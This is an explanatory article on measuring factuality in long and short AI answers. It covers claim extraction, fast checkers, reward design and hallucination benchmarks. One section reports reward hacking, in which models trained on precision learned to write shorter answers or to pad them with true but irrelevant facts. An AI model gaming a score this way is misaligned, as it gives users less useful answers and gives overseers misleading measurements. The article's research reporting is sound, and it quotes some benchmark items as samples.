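F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. If an answer has 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and K is 25, then precision is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 and recall is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. F1@K is then (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

SAFE and VeriScore count only supported claims towards recall, which gives a score of 0.67. Counting all 20 claims would instead give R = 0.80 and a score of 0.77. A loose description of the formula can lead readers to count all the claims. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of supported claims in its recall formula, but its explanation refers to the number of verifiable claims extracted from the answer, which would include the unsupported ones.

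Counting every claim is a mistake because it can reward a model for adding falsehoods. With K at 25, an answer with 15 claims, all supported, scores 0.75 under both versions of the formula. If the model adds five false claims, its score falls to 0.67 under the version that counts only supported claims but rises to 0.77 under the version that counts every claim.

The score also depends on K. The original 20-claim answer would score 0.86 with K at 15 and 0.43 with K at 50. Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of prompt, as the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. Adding a model that makes more claims per answer can therefore change the other models' scores, even though their answers stay the same.

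Wan and colleagues raise two objections to F1@K. One is that K comes from the same extractor whose output is being scored, so an extractor that repeats itself also inflates the target. The other is that recall stops at 1, so once a model has K supported claims it can keep adding trivial truths at no cost. They propose replacing K with K′, the number of claims that people find in that particular answer, and lowering recall whenever the number of supported claims is above or below K′:

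R = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(γ × |S − K′|))

Here γ is a constant that sets how quickly recall falls. The formula penalizes an extractor that produces too many claims, but it brings back the original problem, because an answer with only two claims, both true, has K′ = 2 and S = 2 and gets a perfect score. It measures how closely a pipeline matches human readers and no longer measures whether the answer contained enough. It also requires people to count the claims in every answer.

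It is simpler to report precision together with the abstention rate and the average number of claims, as Min and colleagues recommend. Readers can then see that Vicuna and Alpaca were equally precise but one made far more claims, without having to accept a particular choice of K.

### When extraction goes wrong

Searches and verdicts are only as good as the list of claims they start from. Wan and colleagues went through the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from a single 19-sentence answer and judged 39 of them, or 68%, to be faulty. They group such faults into three types:

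- **Unverifiable claims** are opinions, empty statements or fragments that make no sense alone. "The implications are significant" is one of SAFE's, and another is "A truth are considered to be necessarily true."
- **Redundant claims** repeat one another. SAFE extracted both "A priori knowledge is justified using reason" and "A priori knowledge is based on pure reason", from different sentences.
- **Missing claims** never reach the judge. SAFE's relevance check deleted the statement that a priori knowledge is knowledge independent of experience, which is the definition that the other claims depend on.

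The 68% comes from one answer, and the people who counted the faults were promoting a competing pipeline. The examples also come mostly from a philosophical explanation, which is harder to split into separate facts than a biography. Still, the people who compared SAFE with VeriScore reported similar faults on other texts. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a passage about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on St Helena. The first was only that the house is a place, and the last was that it is among the world's best museums about Napoleon.

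Redundant claims can raise or lower a score. Suppose an answer makes 20 distinct claims, 15 of them supported. If the extractor lists five of the supported claims twice, precision rises from 75% to 80%, but if it lists the five unsupported claims twice, precision drops to 60%. This problem tends to grow with length because long answers often have an introduction and a summary that repeat the main points.

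Wan and colleagues attribute much of this to extracting claims one sentence at a time. An extractor that sees only one sentence cannot detect that an earlier sentence made the same point, or combine a claim spread over several paragraphs. Their pipeline, FaStfact, gives the extractor a much longer piece of the answer, together with the question, and prompts it to list the verifiable claims in a single step. The number of claims came closest to the human count when each piece contained at least 28 sentences or the whole answer. Longer pieces also make the pipeline faster. If the extractor still includes an opinion, the judge can label it unverifiable, and the program removes it before calculating the score.

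To test the fix, people corrected FaStfact's lists of claims for answers to 400 prompts from five existing collections. On average, they left about 15 claims per answer unchanged, revised one, removed one and added two. Most of the extracted claims were therefore usable, and missing claims were now more common than redundant ones.

Wan and colleagues then compared whole pipelines, using their revised F1. Human annotations gave an average score of 0.79. FaStfact gave 0.78, VeriScore 0.90 and SAFE 0.96, so the older pipelines made the answers look much more factual than the annotators judged them to be.

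But the close match between FaStfact's average and people's also depends on errors that cancel out. On biographies, FaStfact gave 0.68 where people gave 0.52, and on HelloBench, a collection of open-ended questions and writing tasks, it gave 0.77 where people gave 0.89. Its scores were slightly too low on the other three collections. Someone who used FaStfact only on biographies would overrate the models by about 0.16, over ten times the gap in the overall average.

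### Does the source support the claim?

Even with a perfect list of claims, the judge can't check them without seeing the evidence. Wan and colleagues found that the snippets on a search results page averaged about 24 words, while the web pages behind them averaged about 7,000. A snippet may confirm that a research paper exists, but it rarely shows what the paper found.

Fan and colleagues designed their test, HalluHard, around this difference. For each claim, their judge separately checks whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the content. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference is correct in every detail, but the paper emphasises that the answers should not change over time.

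Their judge works in four steps:

1. A model extracts claims, each consisting of a reference and the content attributed to it.
2. Another model plans the searches. Each search returns five candidate sources, and the planner stops when it has enough evidence or has searched five times. After each search, the program typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF.
3. The program divides the text of these sources into blocks and keeps those most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
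4. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. If it cannot decide, a model that can search the web freely takes over.

The judge can access whole documents but reads only selected parts of them. It could still miss a footnote that settles a claim, but it has far more information than a judge that reads snippets.

The test has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. After each of the first two answers, another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. For programming, the judge checks each answer as a whole, because a function that seems not to exist may be defined earlier in the same answer. The judge marks an answer as hallucinated if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The table gives the hallucination rates of two models from late 2025.

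| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues summarise both models' hallucination rates with search as about 30%, but only Opus's rate is close to that. The averages also mix two kinds of rate, per claim for the first three subjects and per answer for programming. Across the first three subjects, the rates with search are about 46% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 31% for Opus.

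The very high rates without search are partly due to the task. The model is instructed to cite a paper for every factual claim, and without search it has to recall both a suitable paper and its contents from memory. Half of the research questions come from papers with 30 or fewer citations. Ordinary users who don't ask for references would not necessarily see three false claims out of four.

On the research questions, web search reduced the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a missing or wrong reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that cite a real source which does not support them hardly changed, from 47.2% without search to 46.2% with it. For Opus, that share halved, from 45.4% to 22.6%. These shares are the totals in the table minus the claims with a missing or wrong reference.

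Fan and colleagues give two likely reasons. The models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT also cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read rather than from reading them more carefully.

In the three subjects with citations, models tended to hallucinate more as they answered follow-up questions, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. Each model's input includes the whole conversation, so it can reuse an earlier mistake as if it were fact. In programming, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation, probably because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

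HalluHard controls for length less well than F1@K. It judges five random claims from each answer, which stops long answers from dominating the total. A model can still gain by writing less, though Fan and colleagues argue that the sampling prevents this. A model that makes only five safe claims will score better than one that makes the same five and adds ten risky ones, because the sample will include some of the risky claims.

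### Measuring errors on realistic prompts

Like LongFact, the older FActScore test is now too easy for the best models. With browsing, OpenAI's best models of 2025 had a hallucination rate of about 1% on its biographies. To find more errors, OpenAI also tests its models on prompts from real use of ChatGPT.

Aigazine, a news site, reports that on prompts meant to resemble such use, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For both figures to be right, the responses must have averaged at least seven claims, and more if some contained several errors.

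Such rates are hard to compare over time. According to the same article, the older GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of responses. But OpenAI's earlier chart of ChatGPT traffic gave 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses for the same model. Since the claim rate fell and the response rate rose without a change of model, OpenAI must have changed something about the measurement, perhaps the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. The rates can therefore be safely compared only between models that OpenAI tested together.

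OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different approach, based on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details, has the new model respond, and measures whether the response contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI warns that the rate of responses with any error will be much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations prone to hallucination.

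The second measure is easier to grade because someone has already identified the mistake, so the judge does not have to search the whole response for errors. But it covers only errors that users noticed. It may also overstate a new model's improvement. OpenAI chose the conversations because earlier models had failed on them, so a new model that makes just as many mistakes, but on other questions, would look better.

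OpenAI concludes that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the difference was unclear at the launch in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. The first copies gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, about a threefold difference. A few hours later the figures were 2% and 9.4%, almost a fivefold difference, and by the next day OpenAI had restored the original figures.

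OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around the model and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said judges can also give different verdicts from one run to the next. A two-point difference matters little for a score near 50%, but it is about half of Astra's 4.2%.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card omits the number of test items in the hallucination evaluation. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out the margin of error. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of about 1.8 percentage points in either direction with 500 independent conversations, and about 0.6 with 5,000.

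## How can claim checking be made faster, and what does the speed cost?

Checking more answers narrows the margin of error, but a pipeline like VeriScore needs about 100 seconds and 60 calls per answer. Since 2025, several research groups have built checkers that do less work per answer. Faster checkers are not always less accurate, because some of the work in older pipelines is wasted on repeated claims and searches.

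### Everything in one pass

VeriFastScore, which Rajendhran and colleagues built to replace VeriScore, first uses each sentence of the answer as a search query. It joins the snippets from the top ten results for every sentence into one text of about 4,000 tokens. A small language model then receives the answer and the snippets together and lists claims, marking each as supported or unsupported.

With the shortcut, checking the chatbot's three sentences about Ilona Varga, the invented botanist, would take three searches and one call to a model, while VeriScore would need four searches and seven calls. But the shortcut doesn't rewrite the sentences before searching, so one of the queries would be "A museum there still displays them," which leaves "there" and "them" unexplained.

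Ordinary models do this combined task badly. Given three worked examples in its instructions, GPT-4o found no verifiable claims in about 29% of the test answers. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore ran VeriScore on about 9,000 answers and trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to reproduce the resulting claims and verdicts.

The average time per answer fell from 104 seconds to 23. Rajendhran and colleagues report a speed-up of 6.6 times, although those averages imply about 4.5. They may have averaged the speed-ups of individual answers, which would give a different number. Most of the time saved came from the language models, which took 9.5 seconds instead of 83. Searching still takes 13.5 seconds, more than half of the new total.

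VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and at 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models, since errors on single answers partly cancel in the averages. A correlation can't show a constant bias, because adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. The match is looser for individual claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict and 18% with the opposite verdict, and it missed 15%.

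All these figures measure agreement with another automated checker. VeriScore reads only snippets, so it rejects some true claims. A model trained on its verdicts learns to make the same mistakes, which raises its measured agreement.

The lead author also checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims, from 21 answers, against the snippets. About 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong, and in three quarters of those errors VeriFastScore had accepted a claim that the snippets did not support. It had also missed claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of these it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. The check was small, was done by someone who had built the system, and couldn't detect cases where the snippets were inadequate.

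### Searching only for uncertain claims

A checker can save time by not searching for evidence on claims that hardly need it. FaStfact, the pipeline by Wan and colleagues that extracts claims from long stretches of text, has its extractor label each claim from memory as it extracts it. The label can be definite (supported, non-supported or irrelevant) or hesitant, such as "likely supported". FaStfact accepts a definite label if the extractor gave it a probability above a set threshold, and searches for evidence on all the other claims. Between 58% and 78% of claims skip the search, depending on which model wrote the answers.

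For the remaining claims, FaStfact downloads whole web pages. Wan and colleagues give the example of a claim that the smartphone market grew 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets contained only growth figures for other periods, so its verdict was "not enough evidence". FaStfact downloaded a page with a table showing that yearly sales rose from 297 million phones to 1.42 billion. That is growth of about 37% a year, so the claim is false.

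FaStfact used an average of 5,615 tokens per answer, compared with 22,848 for VeriScore and 49,622 for SAFE. FacTool, an older pipeline, used only 4,480, but it gave the answers an average score of 0.99, far above the human score of 0.79. FaStfact's average score was close to the human one, partly because its errors cancelled out.

The token saving may be smaller than it looks. Wan and colleagues also break down token use by model, and report averages of roughly 15,000 to 30,000 tokens per answer for the four models whose answers make up their test set. At that rate, FaStfact would use about as many tokens as VeriScore. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different settings.

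Annotators agreed with 93% of FaStfact's verdicts on whether a claim was supported, but they were reviewing its output rather than judging the claims independently, which probably raised the agreement. The method also misses some errors because it never searches for evidence on claims that the model is confidently wrong about. Models that judge from memory tend to accept unsupported claims.

### Sharing evidence between claims

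Claims in one answer often concern the same people and events, so a pipeline that searches for each claim separately keeps finding the same pages. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 24% to 67% of the links that earlier pipelines retrieved for an answer were repeats.

Their checker, also called EAVer, is a single small model trained to run the whole process:

1. It lists the claims, rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low, and groups the claims that concern the same person or thing.
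2. If its confidence in every claim in a group is high, it judges the group from memory.
3. Otherwise it searches, summarizes the results in a short memo, and judges the group. The memo stays in the model's input, so it can also use the evidence for later claims.

All four claims about Ilona Varga would probably fall into one group, and a single search might settle most of them. To teach this behavior, Zheng and colleagues gave a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.8, the correct verdicts and had it write demonstrations. They kept 1,447 of these and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to imitate them.

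EAVer made an average of 3.1 searches per answer in tests where VeriFastScore made 15.6, VeriScore 19.2, FActScore 35.9 and SAFE 106.9. These counts leave out calls to language models, which took four fifths of VeriScore's running time, so making 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore does not necessarily save 80% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy with Macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores (which combine precision and recall), one for "supported" verdicts and one for "unsupported" verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are supported and a judge accepts all 100. It is right 80% of the time, and its F1 for supported claims is 89%. But its F1 for unsupported claims is zero because it identifies none of them, so its Macro-F1 is 44%.

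| Checker | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore test set | Macro-F1, FaStfact test set |
|---|---|---|
| EAVer | 73.43% | 74.05% |
| VeriFastScore | 70.55% | 64.99% |
| VeriScore | 63.38% | 60.89% |
| SAFE | 63.40% | 62.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 65.11% | 72.21% |

The labels in the VeriFastScore test set come from VeriScore's original models, so a high score there again means agreement with a model. VeriScore's own score is low because Zheng and colleagues ran it with a different model, GPT-4.1. The FaStfact labels are better evidence because they come from people. VeriFastScore beats the GPT-4.1 version of VeriScore on them, so any errors it inherited from VeriScore did not make it worse than that version. EAVer scores almost five points higher than the best earlier pipeline with search, which scored 69.32%, but less than two points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 without search.

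Macro-F1 covers only the claims that match a claim in the reference list. On the human-labeled set, EAVer's claims matched the list much better than the other pipelines' did, so the pipelines' scores are based on partly different sets of claims.

EAVer doesn't seem to have lost accuracy by searching less. On the human-labeled set, it used 4.1 searches per answer. Removing the grouping raised this to 6.4, removing the memos raised it to 5.7, and searching regardless of confidence raised it to 7.7. Each change also lowered Macro-F1 by about two points. The extra searches may add text that distracts the model.

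EAVer's confidence ratings are a poor guide to which verdicts are right. Its verdicts were correct for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that obscure names lead to precise searches, while familiar subjects bring up pages that are easy to misread. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

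EAVer also accepts many claims it should reject. Its false support rate is 42% on the machine-labeled set and 36% on the human-labeled set. VeriFastScore's rate is slightly lower on the first set, at 38%, and about the same on the second.

### Checking claims in groups

Sharing evidence saves the most when each claim takes a lot of work to check, as in deep research reports. DeepFact-Eval, the checker that Huang and colleagues built for such reports, reads the full report to work out what a claim means in context. It then plans several different searches, summarizes the documents it finds, and asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it runs another round of searches.

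A lite version does this for several related claims at once. The table shows how group size affects the results, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model.

| Claims checked together | Cost per claim | Correct verdicts | Cost of a report with 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 | 83.4% | $348 |
| 5 | $0.30 | 77.9% | $90 |
| 10 | $0.21 | 76.3% | $63 |

Checking claims in groups of five cuts the price to about a quarter but raises the share of wrong verdicts from 16.6% to 22.1%, an increase of a third. Huang and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as minor.

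Nearly all the additional errors are unsupported claims that the checker accepts. It accepts 88% or 89% of supported claims at every group size, but the share of its "supported" verdicts that are correct falls from 86% to 76% when it checks claims in groups of ten. These figures imply that its false support rate rises from roughly a quarter to roughly two fifths. Rechecking only the claims the lite version rejects during screening would miss these errors, which are among the claims it accepts.

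The lite version is still good value compared with the alternatives. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, judged 69.1% of claims correctly at 18 cents per claim. Letting it search more deeply raised the cost to 28 cents but did not improve its accuracy.

### Comparing the savings

| System | How it saves work | Saving | Accuracy or agreement | Source of the labels |
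|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFastScore | Extracts and judges all claims in one pass | 23 seconds per answer, down from VeriScore's 104 | Correlation of 0.80 per answer and 0.94 per model | VeriScore |
| FaStfact | Searches only for uncertain claims | 5,615 tokens per answer, against VeriScore's 22,848 | Average score 0.012 below the human one | People reviewing FaStfact's output |
| EAVer | Shares searches between related claims | 3.1 searches per answer, against 15.6 to 106.9 | Macro-F1 of 73.43% and 74.05% | VeriScore; people |
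| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | Checks related claims together | $0.21 per claim, down from $1.16 | 76.3% correct, down from 83.4% | Experts who revised their verdicts after seeing models' evidence |

The table can't show which system is fastest, because the savings are reported in different units, including seconds, tokens, searches and dollars. It also isn't clear which system is most accurate, because they were tested on such different material. VeriScore is right on only 52.5% of the claims from research reports, and a faster copy of it would presumably do no better on them.

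### Why training needs fast scores

Slow scoring does the most harm in training, because each update to the model has to wait for the scores. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. They timed the original VeriScore at two minutes per answer, so scoring 16,000 answers one at a time would have taken 22 days. They reduced this to under five seconds per answer, or less than a day in total, by sending the requests for each answer to the models simultaneously. But the parallel version does as much computation as the original, and it occupied 32 H100s (expensive Nvidia chips for AI), as many as they used to update the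 model.

Rajendhran and colleagues hoped to use VeriFastScore as a training reward, but they consider even this faster system poorly suited to the purpose. They tried training a version to output only a score, without listing claims, but abandoned it because it reached 75% accuracy on its training data and 45% on new data.

Another option is to do the searching before training begins. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had the original model answer each question eight times and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They used the supported claims as a checklist for that question, and they trained a small model on both the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true without searching. During training, the reward depended on how much of the checklist an answer covered and on the small model's estimates.

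Preparing the checklist took 20 hours, but it can be reused. Computing rewards then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore. However, the checklist contains only facts that the original model could already state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could reinforce the model's existing mistakes, and that the method is not meant to teach new facts.

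### What models learn from a factuality score

A model trained to maximize a score will exploit whatever the score leaves out, which researchers call reward hacking. Precision favors short answers, so a model rewarded for it may learn to say less. Li and colleagues found this when they rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model only for truthfulness. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, its precision rose from 44% to 72%, but its recall fell from 66% to 37%. When they added the checklist to the reward, precision rose only to 55%, but recall was 68%.

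Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that answers can also go off topic. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several rewards and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the original model's. A win rate below 50% means GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
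| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model with the best precision and the most supported claims wrote the least useful answers, because it had learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. F1@K would not have caught this, because it only counts supported claims. The relevance reward, which a judge gives when it prefers the new answer to the original model's, largely solved the problem and lowered precision by less than two points.

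A judge's errors are more dangerous in training than in measurement. A false claim that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a true one, so training can make such claims more common, and the measured hallucination rate will then fall faster than the real one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues recognized this risk and used different models for the rewards and the final evaluation. But both steps used versions of VeriScore that relied on web search, and no people checked the results, so they would have missed any error the two versions shared.

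Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue that partial credit is part of the problem, because a model can earn it by changing its style. Their reward is 1 if a judge finds nothing in the whole answer that contradicts a set of web pages saved in advance, and 0 otherwise. The judge reads the answer once and extracts no claims, so this method can score two to four times as many answers in the same time as a reward based on VeriScore.

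On long answers, the all-or-nothing reward cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 76.2% to 45.8%, while the VeriScore reward cut it to 51.7%. Elsewhere the paper gives a starting rate of 61.9%, with a similar relative reduction of 39%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell by 1.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward. The larger drop might come from rewarding precision without relevance rather than from partial credit itself.

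Chen, Asai and colleagues found that training with an all-or-nothing reward hardly changed the number of correct claims, even though such a reward might favor much shorter answers, since every additional claim is another chance to score zero. They included a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior, and stopped training if any general ability dropped by more than 10%. But the reward penalizes only contradictions, so the model loses no reward for inventing a detail that none of the saved pages mention.

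Later work treats short answers as a known problem. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with both kinds of reward. Its version of the VeriScore reward includes detail and relevance to prevent "overly short responses".

On short questions, whether a model learns to guess depends on the reward for abstaining. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model that maximizes this reward should guess whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. Under the all-or-nothing reward, "I don't know" gets the full 1 because it contradicts nothing, so guessing never scores higher than abstaining. Training with the all-or-nothing reward cut Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong answers on short questions from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model abstained more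 often. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it was still about as accurate as before training.

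## What can be measured cheaply when the truth is supplied in advance?

Every checker described so far has to establish what is true, by searching or from memory, before it can judge a claim. An evaluator can skip that step by choosing tasks for which the truth is supplied in advance. The evaluator can ask short questions with stored answers, or have a model summarize a document and then compare the summary with the document.

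### Short questions with a stored answer

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 with 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single answer that does not change over time. One example is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it without seeing the first one's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed. A third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the stored answers 94.4% of the time. OpenAI attributed about half of the mismatches to problems with the questions or their stored answers, and so estimated the test's error rate at roughly 3%.

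OpenAI also wanted SimpleQA to be hard, so most questions had to be ones that one of its models at the time answered incorrectly. A model's error rate on SimpleQA therefore can't be used to estimate its error rate in ordinary use.

When the stored answer is Weghorst, OpenAI's ChatGPT-based grader should accept a reply that names him and adds the minutes in which he scored. It should reject a reply that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk, even if the reply hedges about Van Dijk, because part of it contradicts the stored answer. A reply that tells the user to look up the answer counts as not attempted.

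Comparing an answer with a stored one is much easier than judging a free claim. Suppose a test asks when Ilona Varga, the invented botanist, described her four mosses, and the stored answer is 1934. If a model replies "1931", the grader only has to notice that the years differ, which takes no knowledge of botany. A claim pipeline would have to extract the claim, search for it and find the right species list. The question also determines what the grader has to judge, so nobody needs to decide how to split the answer or which parts are verifiable. Grading 3,000 short answers takes 3,000 model calls, while checking 3,000 long ones takes 180,000 at VeriScore's 60 calls per answer.

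OpenAI summarizes SimpleQA results with an F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of attempted questions it gets right:

F = 2 × right answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions has an F-score of 120 ÷ 190, or 63%. If it guesses on one of the questions it skipped, its expected score rises if the guess has more than a 32% chance of being right, so the F-score can reward answers that are probably wrong.

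### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built AA-Omniscience to discourage such guessing. In the original version, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, a program running on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software. People only reviewed the results. The program also rewrote or deleted ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program rewrote it as a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

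The tested models get no search tools. Their instructions tell them to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A grading model then chooses between four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the stored answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton:

- "24.8" is correct;
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough;
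- "28.0" is incorrect;
- "I'm not certain" is not attempted.

Even this kind of grading involves some judgement. The grader's instructions require numbers to be right to the last significant figure of the stored answer, so "100.2 million" is correct when the stored answer is 100 million. But in one of their worked examples, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the stored answer is 28. In another, a reply that admits to not knowing the answer and then offers two possible names, one of them right, counts as not attempted.

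The grades yield two numbers. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could subtract half a point per error instead of a whole one, which would lower that threshold to a third.

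In the 2025 results, GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, compared with Grok 4's 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered more questions wrongly (about 49% of the total) than correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score, 4.8, with only 36% accuracy. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced this test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

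The grader has changed too. Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini 2.5 Flash model because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to GPT-5.6 Luna, also citing agreement with human judgement but giving no figure. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point. This is weak evidence about the hallucination rates, because the index combines many tests and the same update changed three other tests.

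### Leading models in autumn 2026

The table gives hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience for October and November 2026. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% (calculated) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
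| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for Astra comes from the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Those for Opus and for Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last two come from its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

News reports disagree about Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports a rise from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, while Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives 4.2% for Carbon. The effort setting almost certainly explains the difference. Artificial Analysis tested Carbon at high effort for its launch article, and its results page lists 4% for medium effort, which fits Voss's figure. A difference in test version is unlikely, because Voss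 names version 1.1 and the index in the launch article seems to use the same one. Chance can't explain the seven-point gap either, since each rate covers at least several hundred questions.

More reasoning may make Carbon guess more, but Claude Fable 5.2 shows no such pattern. Between high and maximum effort, its accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, and its share of wrong answers stayed at 12% or 13%.

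Voss also writes that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which overstates the problem. Voss places Carbon among the models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it answered at most 2.3% of all questions incorrectly.

Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test and also has one of the highest hallucination rates in the table. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, so it answered 12% of the questions wrong and gave partial answers or none to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is the wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not get right, which is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. (Both inputs are rounded, so the real rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrong on the older version of the test, compared with Fable's 12%.

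The high rate and the high accuracy are partly connected. The rate's denominator is the number of questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and as the model learns more, a larger share of those are questions it answers wrongly rather than declines. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 90. Its rate is 120 ÷ 210, or 57%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the declined questions, the rate rises to 120 ÷ 200, or 60%, though it makes no new mistakes.

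This can lower a model's ranking. The company's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The ten new right answers raise accuracy by one point, which adds 0.10 to the index, but the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.14.

A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it answers few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B has the lowest rate on the results page after the two Gemini models, at 8%. Judging by its name, it is a very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy generally rises with size. It probably gets its low rate by declining to answer most questions. Readers need the accuracy or the net score next to the hallucination rate to tell such a model from one that answers many questions correctly and rarely guesses.

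### Comparing a summary with its source

A stored answer works for a question about one fact, but an article has too many acceptable summaries to store. A summary checker instead uses the article as the reference and measures faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports each statement in the summary.

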